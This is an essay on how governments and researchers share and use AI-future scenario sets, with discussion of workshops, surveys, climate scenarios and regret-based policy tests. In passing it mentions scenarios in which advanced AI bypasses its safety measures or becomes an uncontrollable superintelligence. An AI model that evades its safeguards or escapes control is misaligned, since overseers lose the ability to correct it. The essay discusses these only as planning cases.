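The term later became so popular that Susan Leigh Star wrote an article to limit its use, *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière* (2010), known in English as *This Is Not a Boundary Object*. She complained that most writers had adopted only the idea that different people can interpret the same object differently. That is true of almost everything, so almost everything would qualify. Her example was the American flag, which means different things to different people. Stoytcheva explains in *The American flag in context* that Star thought it more interesting to study the people whose work is connected through the flag.

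According to Star, the groups must have work to do together and must move back and forth between the loose common version and their own detailed ones. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, part of a university guide to the subject, emphasizes the shared work most. The idea of a boundary object also fits badly where the groups are very large and varied, or small and similar.

For a scenario set, this suggests four tests:

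1. Do the groups use the set for a task they share?
2. Does each scenario stay recognisably the same when another group uses it?
3. Can the groups work together while disagreeing about which future is likely or good?
4. Can one group's reading change the set that the others use?

### What 32 members of the public made of the 2023 scenarios

In 2023 the Government Office for Science commissioned the research company Thinks to discuss the Office's first five scenarios with members of the public. Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions about AI. Each person attended two workshops, one face to face and one online. In the first, they ranked four factors by importance, discussed each scenario's risks, opportunities and plausibility, and then reconsidered their rankings. In the second, they reviewed the researchers' summary of their views and discussed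 who should act on them.

The participants agreed that safety mattered most. They wanted AI to be useful but would accept less capable systems if those were safer, and they wanted safety measures to come before advances in capability. They valued constraints on AI mainly as a way to make it safe.

They were less united on which futures were plausible:

| Scenario | What participants thought of its plausibility |
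|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible, and some thought it was already starting |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable, along with the public backlash, though a few expected only teething problems |
| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible if government regulates AI badly |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Mixed views, with some finding it quite plausible given the pace of progress |
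| AI Disappoints | Divided between those who remembered past hype and those who expected society to keep pushing AI forward |

The experts had also split over Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. Some thought such advanced AI implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for. But the experts and the public may have judged different versions of the scenario. The main summary describes a system that may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. The summary printed beside the public's views describes a more alarming system, which may be able to bypass its safety measures. One participant cited the danger that AI could "bypass security" as a reason not to take the risk.

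Participants liked AI Disappoints best. One said that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". The main risk they saw was wasted money. Officials had reason to be gloomier, because they hoped AI would end Britain's long productivity stagnation, and in this scenario it doesn't. The full scenario also includes a brief financial crisis, biased decisions and criminals who use AI against vulnerable people. The two groups could agree on all these details and still rank the scenario differently.

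The office had left out benign futures, so participants were choosing among five troubled ones, and they also said they didn't want AI too weak to bring real benefits. Their choice therefore doesn't show that the public wants AI to fail. Nobody asked them about a future like Augmented Growth, where AI is both useful and secure, because the office didn't write that scenario until 2026.

A larger problem is that the organisers changed one of the uncertainties for the public. The experts' version, "ownership, access and constraints", covered who controls AI, how easily people can get it and what limits its supply. The public's version, "constraints", covered anything that could slow AI's development, including stricter regulation and stronger laws. The Government Office for Science explains that participants couldn't otherwise have discussed regulation in the ranking exercise. That was a good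 reason, since most people discussing the future of AI will want to talk about the law. But the scenarios are policy-off, so none of them contains new British regulation.

This makes some of the answers hard to interpret. Some participants called AI Disappoints ideal because it combined high safety with high constraints. In the published scenario, inaccurate systems, poor data and investors' loss of interest hold AI back. Any participants who had regulation in mind were praising something the scenario doesn't include. The organisers also left geopolitics out of the ranking, although it was one of the experts' five uncertainties, so the exercise can't show how the public would weigh international cooperation against safety.

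The participants raised issues that matter to experts. When discussing the scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce, they asked how the economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. The 2026 scenarios Transformation Economy and Take-Off contain opposite answers to that question. Participants also wanted government to stop companies from making staff redundant, and to use taxes to pay for retraining.

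There is little sign that these readings changed the scenario set. The office put the public's concern for safety among its key findings, but it attributes the 2026 changes in the axes to peer review. The messages it drew from the workshops for policymakers are mostly about communication, such as how to explain safety measures so that people feel confident. That is close to what Farber and Lakhtakia had hoped for.

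The workshops were a useful consultation, though the office admits they were smaller and quicker than they should have been. But they don't meet Star's standard, because the public and the experts had no task in common and the scenarios changed between one group and the other.

### A shared baseline for government

Officials in different departments do share work, so the 2026 set has a better chance. In its foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, says she wants departments to use the scenarios as a "shared baseline" to keep their long-term plans consistent. The Government Office for Science kept the scenarios broad and encourages each policy team to work out what they would mean for its own area. This closely resembles Star and Griesemer's description of a loose common version with detailed local ones.

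Evidence that the scenarios have been used falls short of the ambition for them. According to the foreword, departments have used the 2023 set to stress test policies, but it gives no examples. The clearest published case is the Department of Health and Social Care's adaptation of the 2026 set, which shows that at least one department put real work into using the scenarios.

That adaptation also shows how departments can stop sharing a baseline. The health department dropped both scenarios in which AI progress slows. Suppose it plans a retraining scheme with the Department for Work and Pensions, which has kept all five scenarios. Officials from both departments could truthfully say they had tested the scheme against the government's AI scenarios, but only those from Work and Pensions would have considered what happens if the technology comes late.

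Grinnell let collectors go where they liked but made them record what they had done, and the same approach would work here. A department that adapts the scenario set could attach a short note listing which scenarios it kept, what it changed and why, and send a copy to the Government Office for Science. The office would then learn which parts departments find useless, and one group's interpretation of the scenarios could lead to changes in the common set.

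Stricter control would also be risky. Star, quoted by Moore, observed that administrators often try to standardise a boundary object and remove the difference between its loose and detailed forms. If every department had to use all five scenarios unaltered, health officials might well go back to planning without them.

A scenario set loses some of its meaning when other people summarise it. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), which appeared on a news site for civil servants three weeks after the scenarios, is mostly accurate. But it describes each axis as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome, when the axes run between two extreme outcomes. A 5 for global cooperation means close cooperation, which isn't especially unpredictable. An official who learned the scoring from this article would misread every chart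 in the set.

The article also lists the office's advice to departments, which includes asking how citizens and service providers would read the scenarios. This is a good question, but officials will be guessing unless they ask some citizens. Someone who sees slow AI progress as a disappointment might not guess that the public's favourite scenario in 2023 was the one in which AI progressed slowly.

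### Putting the same questions to different groups

Surveys avoid one weakness of the workshops, because every group sees the same words. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In a round it reported in June 2026, it asked all three groups when they expected its "rapid" scenario to arrive. The panel includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute weights the results to match the American population, but many of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier research, so they probably still think harder about such questions than most people do.

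Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups about AI's economic effects: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically assume 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. The experts expected growth of around 4% if AI progress was rapid.

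This agreement is surprising because in the workshops the public sounded much more frightened than the experts. It suggests that the groups may differ less in what they expect than in what they care about. The workshop participants worried most about who gets the money and who loses a job, which a growth rate doesn't show.

Matching medians can also hide different reasoning. One respondent might choose 2.5% after estimating how far AI will raise productivity, and another because it sounds like a normal growth rate. Medians that differ don't show the reasons for the disagreement either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values.

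Experts don't have a single view either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the panel's forecasts also fell far short of claims by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent.

People may understand a scenario differently even when its wording is identical. According to a summary quoted in *Introducing LEAP*, a discussion of the panel's launch, experts gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* says the full definition of the same scenario describes "nearly AGI or AGI outright". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do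 almost any intellectual task a person can.) Two people could therefore give the scenario the same probability while expecting very different futures.

People's reasons are the best place to look for such differences, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of them. A government that wanted to compare its experts with the public could first run workshops to find out which words people misunderstand and which subjects are missing, then survey larger groups with the improved questions. The British workshops showed that people wanted to discuss regulation, so a later survey could have asked about it separately, without changing the meaning of an existing axis.

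### Two stories that went far beyond their first readers

Most people who encounter a scenario read it online or hear about it from someone else, without ever taking part in a workshop or survey. It isn't obvious how much of their understanding of the scenario they share.

In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. OpenBrain faces the same dilemma when the story splits, so Vance was plainly discussing the scenario's substance. He could do so without accepting its forecast of superintelligence.

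Among researchers, *AI 2027* meets most of the criteria for a boundary object. Critics such as titotal worked through its models and got some of them corrected. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed on policies in a joint essay without agreeing on timing. These researchers shared a text and a task, and they influenced each other's work.

The wider public has less in common with them. Millions of people have watched a YouTube film that retells the story, and many more know only the title. The title is misleading by itself, because the authors' median dates were all later than 2027. In January 2026, the *Guardian* covered the group's revised forecasts under a headline saying that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Someone who knew AI 2027 only as a date would have taken this as a failed prophecy, because they hadn't read the whole story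 and didn't know that the race ending was one of two and that its date had always been uncertain.

Citrini Research, a small American firm that writes for investors, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has passed 10% and share prices have fallen by more than a third. AI works so well that companies replace their office staff with it. The displaced workers stop spending, which hurts other companies, and those companies cut costs by buying more AI. The essay opens with a statement that it is a scenario, not a prediction.

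American shares fell the next day, with the S&P 500 losing about 1% and the Dow Jones about 1.7%, and many news reports blamed the essay. Shares in some companies that the essay had described as victims, including DoorDash and American Express, fell much further. This is the best evidence that the essay had an effect, since a general scare would not have hit those companies in particular.

The evidence that the scenario moved the market as a whole is much weaker. Investors were also reacting to new tariffs that President Trump had announced that weekend, after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones. IBM's shares fell about 13% after Anthropic promoted its AI as a way to modernise the kind of old software that IBM maintains. One day's prices aren't enough to separate these causes, or to show that a scenario sank the stock market.

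Even if the essay moved some share prices, that wouldn't show that investors understood or believed it. A trader who thought the story was nonsense could still have sold DoorDash after reading only the title and a list of companies, because other people seemed likely to sell.

The essay did give economists a common reference point. Critics, including the trading firm Citadel Securities, argued about how quickly companies would adopt AI and whether lost wages would reduce total spending. Participants in the 2023 workshop had already raised the question about spending when they wondered who would buy anything in a nation of unemployed people.

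A simple way to find out what understanding of a scenario people share is to ask them what causes its main event and which assumption, if false, would prevent that event. Someone who understands Citrini's argument might answer that the crisis depends on nothing replacing the spending of people who lose their jobs, while someone who knows only the title will probably say that AI causes a crash.

### How a worst case came to be read as a forecast

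Climate research has the longest experience of sharing scenarios between groups. The IPCC divides its work among physical scientists, researchers who study the effects of climate change, and researchers who study how to limit it. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a critical assessment of the panel, describes its emissions scenarios as boundary objects between these groups. One group models how economies and energy systems could produce emissions, and the others use the results to study the climate and the damage. Because the groups start from the same scenarios, they can combine their findings without agreeing on how likely each scenario is.

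The system works well for research, but according to the chapter, a scenario's assumptions and limitations "often do not travel with" it. The best-known case is the scenario RCP8.5. Researchers published it in 2011 to represent very high emissions, which would warm the world by nearly 5°C by 2100. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that it stood at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without new climate policy. Many people nevertheless came to present it as "business as usual", the most likely result of doing nothing. According to the paper, this was partly due to poor communication between the energy modellers who developed the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

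People who need one number will choose one scenario, even when they are told to use several. The IPCC's 1992 scenarios came with explicit advice to use the full range, but researchers often took a single high-emissions scenario, IS92a, as their baseline.

*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) made a serious case for continuing to use RCP8.5. It found that the scenario matched total historical emissions to within 1% and was also the best match up to mid-century under the policies of the time. This supports using RCP8.5 to plan a sea wall for 2050, but is much weaker support for telling the public what 2100 will probably be like, because several scenarios can stay close together for decades before they separate.

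In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the next generation of climate scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 had become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends. President Trump responded in May that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, according to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*. But RCP8.5 wasn't a forecast, and the new paper came from researchers whose scenarios the IPCC is expected to use, not from the IPCC.

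Supporters of climate policy can make the same mistake in the other direction, overstating progress by treating the worst case as the forecast. Hausfather and colleagues compare the new medium scenario with the average of the older scenarios without new policy, and estimate that progress on policy and technology has lowered projected warming in 2100 by about 0.7°C. Using RCP8.5, the worst case, as the baseline would give 1.7°C, more than twice as much.

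*Scenarios* objects to calling any of this misuse because people understand the purpose of a baseline differently. That is a fair defence of an engineer who deliberately tests a design against a high scenario, but it isn't a good defence of someone who tells the public that the world is heading for that scenario, because the scenario's makers didn't claim it was likely.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, but they say they expect their highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. That statement is short enough to print beside every chart, and a similar one might have kept some readers from treating RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome.

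The British AI set could use one too. The scenario most at risk of becoming "business as usual" is probably Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy, because the Government Office for Science describes both as futures in which AI progress continues on current trends. Take-Off is less at risk because it is obviously extreme. A minister could easily take a continuation of current trends as the default, and employment policy would differ greatly depending on which of the two scenarios the minister heard about first.

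## Testing a policy when people weigh outcomes differently

A stress test checks how a policy performs in each scenario of a set. Whether the policy performs well depends partly on values, because one official may care more about growth and another about safety.

### The British stress test

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's handbook for officials, describes a two-hour workshop for up to 16 people:

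1. The organisers introduce the scenarios, with a one-page handout for each (20 minutes).
2. They explain the policy options and check that everyone understands the aims (10 minutes).
3. Each group takes one scenario, imagines that the world is as described, and decides whether each policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification (60 minutes).
4. Everyone reviews the verdicts in a table, with policies down the side and scenarios across the top (30 minutes).

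Officials can proceed with a policy that works in every scenario and revise one that works in none. If a policy works only in some, they can modify it or keep it as a contingency plan. *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), a worksheet for organisers, repeats the handbook's most important rule, that groups mustn't change a scenario to make a policy work better.

Suppose a department tests a retraining scheme funded by income tax. In Slow Burn, most job losses are among junior staff in a few sectors, so a small scheme would be enough. In Transformation Economy, only half of the people replaced by AI find new work, while income tax receipts fall and welfare costs rise. Many more people would need the scheme, but there would be less money to fund it. Knowing this is useful whatever people's values are, and the department could respond by finding another source of funding.

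The verdicts are cruder. The office's blank table, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), replaces "redundant" with "will not work", but the two mean different things. Retraining could be redundant in Augmented Growth, where the labour market adapts without it and the money would be wasted. In Take-Off, retraining people for other office jobs would not work, because AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task, and those people would be left without help.

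Each cell of the table also holds only one word, so a group that thinks a policy is good for growth but bad for safety has to weigh one against the other before filling in the cell. Because a different group judges each scenario, a policy may look robust in one column and weak in the next only because the second group was more cautious. Organisers could reduce this problem by giving every group the same written criteria and asking for a separate verdict on each criterion.

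The handbook warns about groupthink and people defending their favourite policies, and calls a single workshop "rough and ready". The Government Office for Science also suggests testing plans against shocks. In one example, official checks on AI systems fail because nobody can evaluate a very general system in all its uses. In another, which is a welcome shock, the whole world supports the same safety standards.

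### Working back from a wanted future

For backcasting, the handbook allows four to five hours over two workshops:

1. Introduce the preferred future.
2. List how it differs from the present.
3. Build a timeline backwards, asking at each point what had to happen first.
4. Mark each critical event as wholly, partly or not at all within the team's control.
5. For events the team can control, decide what to do now, and ask who would lose out.
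6. For the others, find out who controls them and how to influence those people.
7. Write an action plan.

Working backwards from a preferred outcome can reveal inconvenient causes. Someone who wants the steady employment of Augmented Growth would have to ask why firms in that scenario keep people involved in most tasks. They do so partly because of law and social attitudes, and partly because a shortage of computing power limits how much work they can automate. A government that built data centres to speed up growth could therefore remove one of the things keeping people in work.

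The main weakness is that the team asks who would lose out only at step 5, when it has already chosen the future it wants. RAND's *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (2025) describes a workshop that avoided this by offering 12 business leaders, policymakers and technologists two good futures for 2045. In Rising Choir, AI supports local production and direct democracy at every level of society. The RAND team wrote the other, The Singularis, as a less decentralised counterpart. A government could backcast from two such futures and start with any steps that appear on both timelines.

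### Searching thousands of computed futures

A workshop can cover perhaps five scenarios. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), uses a computer to cover thousands:

1. The people making the decision list their policy options, the uncertainties and the outcomes they care about. Analysts build or borrow a model that connects them.
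2. The computer runs the model for each policy with many different combinations of assumptions.
3. Analysts mark every run in which a policy fails to meet a chosen standard, then search for the conditions that those runs share.
4. They change the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again.

This method produces scenarios at the end of the analysis, rather than starting with them as an ordinary stress test does. The scenarios describe the conditions in which a particular plan fails. When RAND researchers applied the method to a water agency in Southern California, they found that its plan did worst under a combination of a drier region, a supply of imported water reduced by climate change, and less rain soaking into the ground. The agency could see what to watch and prepare for without knowing how likely each future was.

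The method doesn't remove value judgements, because somebody has to decide what counts as failure. A water company might define failure by cost, while its customers might define it by how often the taps run dry. Lempert and his colleagues allowed for such differences in 2003 when they called a strategy robust if it did reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across many plausible futures and by the values of the different parties to the decision. People who use the word now often leave out the parties' differing values.

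For AI, the harder problem is finding a model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides one that turns assumptions about AI's capability into figures for growth, wages and unemployment. In its extreme scenario, the American economy is growing by 15% a year by 2030 while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper illustrates the model with three scenarios, but an analyst could run it thousands of times to find out when an unemployment benefit system would run out of money. The analyst couldn't use it to test a treaty or a licensing law meant to prevent an AI disaster, because disasters aren't among the results it calculates.

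### The same scenarios with a different winner

A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does there than the best available policy would. A common rule is to find each policy's largest regret in any scenario and choose the policy with the smallest one.

This example uses invented figures. Policy P subsidises AI adoption, and policy Q requires developers of advanced models to have a licence. Each policy gets a score out of 10 for growth and another for harm avoided, and higher scores are better.

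| Growth, harm avoided | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (subsidies) | 6, 5 | 8, 3 | 9, 0 |
| Q (licences) | 3, 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 5 |

A policy's overall score is the sum of its figures, each multiplied by its weight. If growth and harm avoided count equally, P scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 in Take-Off. Q scores 5 there, so P's regret is 0.5. If growth has a quarter of the weight, P scores 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 0 = 2.25.

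| Weight on growth | Policy | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | P | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| One half | Q | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 1 |
| One quarter | P | 5.25 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| One quarter | Q | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5 | 0 |

Policy P ranks first with equal weights, and policy Q ranks first when harm avoided gets three quarters of the weight. The scenarios and the estimates of what the policies would do are the same in both cases.

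If *w* is the weight on growth, then around the middle of its range P's largest regret is 5 − 9*w*, in Take-Off, and Q's is 4*w* − 1, in Slow Burn. The two are equal when *w* is 6/13, or about 46%, and the rule's choice of policy changes at that point. Two ministers who gave growth 45% and 50% of the weight would hardly notice that they disagreed, but the rule would give them different policies.

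The choice of scenarios can reverse the result too. With equal weights, a department that ignored Slow Burn would find that Q has no regret and P still has 0.5, so it would choose Q. The health department similarly dropped the scenarios in which AI progress slows.

Adding a losing option can change which option wins, because regret is measured against the best available choice. Suppose someone proposes banning advanced models, and with equal weights the ban scores 7 overall in Take-Off and 2 in the other scenarios. The ban's largest regret is 3.5, so it loses. But adding it raises P's largest regret to 2.5 and Q's to 2, which puts Q ahead of P. Analysts should therefore publish the overall scores as well as the regrets, and say which options they compared.

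### Whether any action is low-regret

Governments like to find actions that are worth taking whatever happens, and often call them "low-regret" or "no-regrets". Q is literally a no-regrets policy when growth gets a quarter of the weight, but it is the worse of the two policies when the weights are equal. Calling a policy "no-regrets" is therefore incomplete without saying whose values are assumed.

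In its first AI scenario report, the Government Office for Science named three low-regret areas: dealing with bias in AI models, improving people's AI skills, and strengthening international collaboration. It argued that each would probably be part of a better future, or would improve all the scenarios. This does not show that the actions are low-regret, which would require comparing each one with what else the money and effort could have achieved.

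People disagree about what fairness requires, even when they agree that bias should be dealt with. Suppose one group of borrowers repays loans more often than another. Statisticians have proved that an imperfect scoring system generally can't be equally well calibrated for both groups and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. Regulators have to choose between these two kinds of fairness, and people who wanted the other kind will have reason to regret the choice.

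Skills training does well in most of the scenarios. In Take-Off, however, most people "can no longer contribute meaningfully through cognitive labour", so someone who cared mainly about poverty would wish the government had spent the money on income support instead. The office drew up its list for the 2023 set, which had no scenario quite like this. But basic training is cheap, so even that person would be unlikely to regret it much.

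International collaboration is the most doubtful of the three. In Augmented Growth, allies agree on safety standards but suspect that some countries are secretly breaking them, so the countries that comply are at a disadvantage. Someone who wants medical breakthroughs as soon as possible may also regret an agreement that slows research. The office listed the pace of change as a trade-off, along with how open models should be and who should benefit. It sensibly kept these trade-offs separate from the low-regret list, but collaboration involves at least one of them.

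The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports on a meeting where members of Congress and security experts looked for "no regrets" actions on AI misuse, proliferation and loss of control. The participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could pose serious risks even though its timing is uncertain. People who agree on this can still disagree about how much growth they would give up to reduce the risks.

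A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies on work, welfare and tax under disruption ranging from mild to a world with almost no human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level. AI agents carried out the evaluation, so their instructions about what to value matter as much as the economics. In an essay with the same title, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess 11 policies separately on people's agency, their welfare, feasibility and durability across scenarios. That layout is more useful to readers with different priorities, because they can see where each policy is strong before the results are combined.

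### What happens when groups decide inside a scenario

RAND goes further than a stress test in its "Day After AGI" exercises, which put players in charge during an imagined emergency for American national or economic security (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). One player acts as National Security Advisor and leads the group in working out what the emergency means. Girven, one of the organisers, says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness", and treats the players' arguments, decisions and hesitations as data.

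*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026), a report RAND funded itself, draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. *Infinite Potential* concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the American government now has.

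Hearing the same warning from so many groups is good evidence that people with relevant experience don't trust the existing tools, but weaker evidence that the tools would fail. The games were about AI causing profound economic disruption, so players had no chance to find that the disruption might be mild. The 26 games also weren't independent tests, because they shared two scenarios and one organiser. A useful check would be to run some games with a slower scenario and see whether players still expected the safety net to fail.

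The Canadian government considered a broader range of futures at a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. Its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held the workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part after receiving a background paper. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes five scenarios for 2030 built from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are in the lead.

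| Scenario | What it involves | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Today's AI, but easier to control | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced AI that people mostly control, in a vulnerable society | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | Cooperate to reduce the risk of war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
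| Rogue ASI | At least one ASI that nobody can control | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

The main finding was that governments must prepare for all of these scenarios, including AI at or beyond human level within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios to bring out neglected security risks, so it isn't surprising that the workshop found many. They invited participants to comment on a draft, but say that the final report doesn't necessarily reflect everyone's views, so readers can't tell from the list of recommendations how many of the 30 people supported each one.

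International cooperation appears in the last three rows, but the three agreements would be very different. One limits weapons, one shares out power, and one stops a technology. A country that expected to own the single controllable ASI might sign the first and refuse the second. An action can look good in every scenario if its description is vague enough to mean something different in each. This weakens the case that cooperation is robust here, and it also weakens the British claim about collaboration.

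Cass-Beggs and da Mota handle values better in their advice on regulation. They want scientists to estimate the benefits and risks of a proposed system, and a political process involving citizens to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the two groups disagreed, everyone could at least see whether the dispute was about the estimates or the acceptable level of risk.

### Proceeding without agreed values

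Analysts don't have to choose the weights. They can show the result for several and leave the choice to ministers, who answer to voters for it. Suppose the example had a third option, policy R, with smaller subsidies and licences only for the most capable models. Its invented scores are (5, 5) in Slow Burn, (7, 4) in Transformation Economy and (7, 3) in Take-Off. The largest regrets are:

| Weight on growth | P (subsidies) | Q (licences) | R (some of each) |
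|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.75 | 0 | 1 |
| One half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three quarters | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |

R is never the only best option, but its regret never exceeds 1. People who can't agree on weights might still agree on R for different reasons. Such a compromise won't always exist, and deciding whether a regret of 1 is acceptable is another value judgement.

Some people reject weighting because it lets enough growth make up for any amount of harm. They may prefer a minimum, such as a score of at least 3 for harm avoided in every scenario. That rules out P, which scores 0 in Take-Off, and keeps Q and R.

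Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes a search for actions that would be widely acceptable to people with opposing interests. In July, 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international bodies met in Washington. They considered a slow future and a fast one for 2030, then worked back to actions worth starting in 2026 in either case. Small groups revised a list of proposals and voted on the most promising.

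In the discussions about the United States, the proposals with more support included taxes on wealth created by AI, wider collective bargaining, better unemployment insurance and much more training. Participants didn't agree on which tax to use, so some of that support may disappear when somebody drafts a law.

The organisers also published the disagreements. American participants generally thought training was a priority in both futures. Participants discussing the rest of the world were more likely to think it mattered mainly in the slow future, and preferred public investment and social protection in the fast one, so for them a large training programme would not be low-regret. Some participants opposed government stakes in AI companies, and many worried that none of the proposals was big enough for the fast future.

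After a stress test, a department could record whether each person who objects doubts what would happen in the scenario, doubts what the policy would do, or weighs the outcomes differently. New evidence could settle the first two kinds of objection. A new government could reverse a decision about how to weigh the outcomes without any new evidence, and officials reconsidering the policy could then start with the recorded objections of that kind.

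## Checking a set against events and revising it

New evidence can settle a policy dispute only if people agree on which scenario it supports. They should agree on this before the evidence arrives, because someone who already favours a scenario can read almost any event as confirming it.

### Setting signposts in advance

A signpost is an observable event or measure that shows which scenario the world is moving towards. The Government Office for Science tells users of its 2026 scenario set to ask what they would need to monitor to see which future was coming, but leaves them to choose the measures.

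The scenarios supply some signposts. In Transformation Economy, AI models that anyone can download are about 18 months behind the best ones, while in Open Frontier the gap is small. The office put the real gap at around three months, citing the research group Epoch AI. A department could decide now that a gap of nine months would count as a move towards Transformation Economy, make one official responsible for checking the estimate twice a year, and write down what it would do if the gap grew that large. Unemployment would be a worse signpost, because it would rise too late for the department to prepare a retraining scheme before one was needed.

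Signposts also fail when the scenarios are too similar to tell apart. In the Centre for Future Generations' slowest scenario, the computing power of the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year, and in its fastest 3.5-fold, so after one year the two differ by a factor of only 1.4. Outsiders can't measure training runs that precisely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than the year-old GPT-4.5, but it called its uncertainty extremely wide.

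When the world passes a signpost, the right response depends on what has changed:

| What has happened | Response |
|---|---|
| A scenario's score no longer fits its story | Rescore it |
| The world has moved past one end of an axis, or the axis covers two things that have separated | Redefine the axis |
| A scenario can no longer happen by its end date | Drop it, or restart it from the present |
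| A premise that every scenario shares has turned out to be false | Start again |

Passing one signpost doesn't confirm the rest of a scenario. If downloadable models fell nine months behind, that would be evidence about who controls AI, but not about whether unemployment will reach recession levels.

### A failed forecast and a scenario that did not happen

A scenario in an exploratory set doesn't fail when events contradict it, as a forecast would, because it isn't meant as a prediction. When a set contains five contrasting futures, at least four won't happen as written. Low British unemployment in 2030, for example, would not mean that the Transformation Economy scenario had failed. The set would have failed if a department's scheme passed stress tests against all five scenarios and then collapsed under conditions that none of them contained.

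AI 2027 is harder to judge because Kokotajlo and colleagues offered it as a forecast, so its dates and numbers can be wrong. But in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that specific hypotheses are useful even when a particular one is unlikely. It is fairer to score the forecast's predictions separately and see whether they err in the same direction than to call the whole forecast a failure because one event in the plot didn't occur.

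### What the British office changed

The Government Office for Science wrote its first scenario set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. AI changed a great deal in that time. In March 2024, the best systems could complete software tasks of roughly 4 minutes about half the time. By February 2026, they could do the same with tasks of roughly 12 hours.

The office gives events as its reason for revising the set: more capable AI, much more investment and use, and a new geopolitical landscape. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong, cheaply trained model in January 2025, and American policy had shifted from safety towards growth. The office rewrote the evidence and every story, but kept the method and the 2030 end date. Augmented Growth was new, and an annex explains the changes to the other four scenarios:

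| 2026 scenario | Change from the closest 2023 scenario | The office's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 | Open models would still be fairly accessible, and this is the lowest plausible adoption |
| Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 | AI progress slows in this scenario |
| Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 | Widespread job losses require many firms to adopt AI |
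| Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 | It absorbed a less safe scenario, and the AI race is a main theme |

None of these reasons refers to anything that happened after 2023. The change to Transformation Economy corrects a weakness in the original 2023 version, which combined widespread job losses with middling use of AI. A team could find faults like that by rereading its own scenarios, without waiting for events.

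The adoption score for the slowest scenario fell even though ChatGPT's weekly users had grown from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. The fall is consistent with that growth because the 2026 scores are relative to the present. But anyone who compared the two sets could conclude that the office now expected less use of AI. The office could prevent this by publishing a description of the present beside each axis and keeping the old descriptions when it revises the scale.

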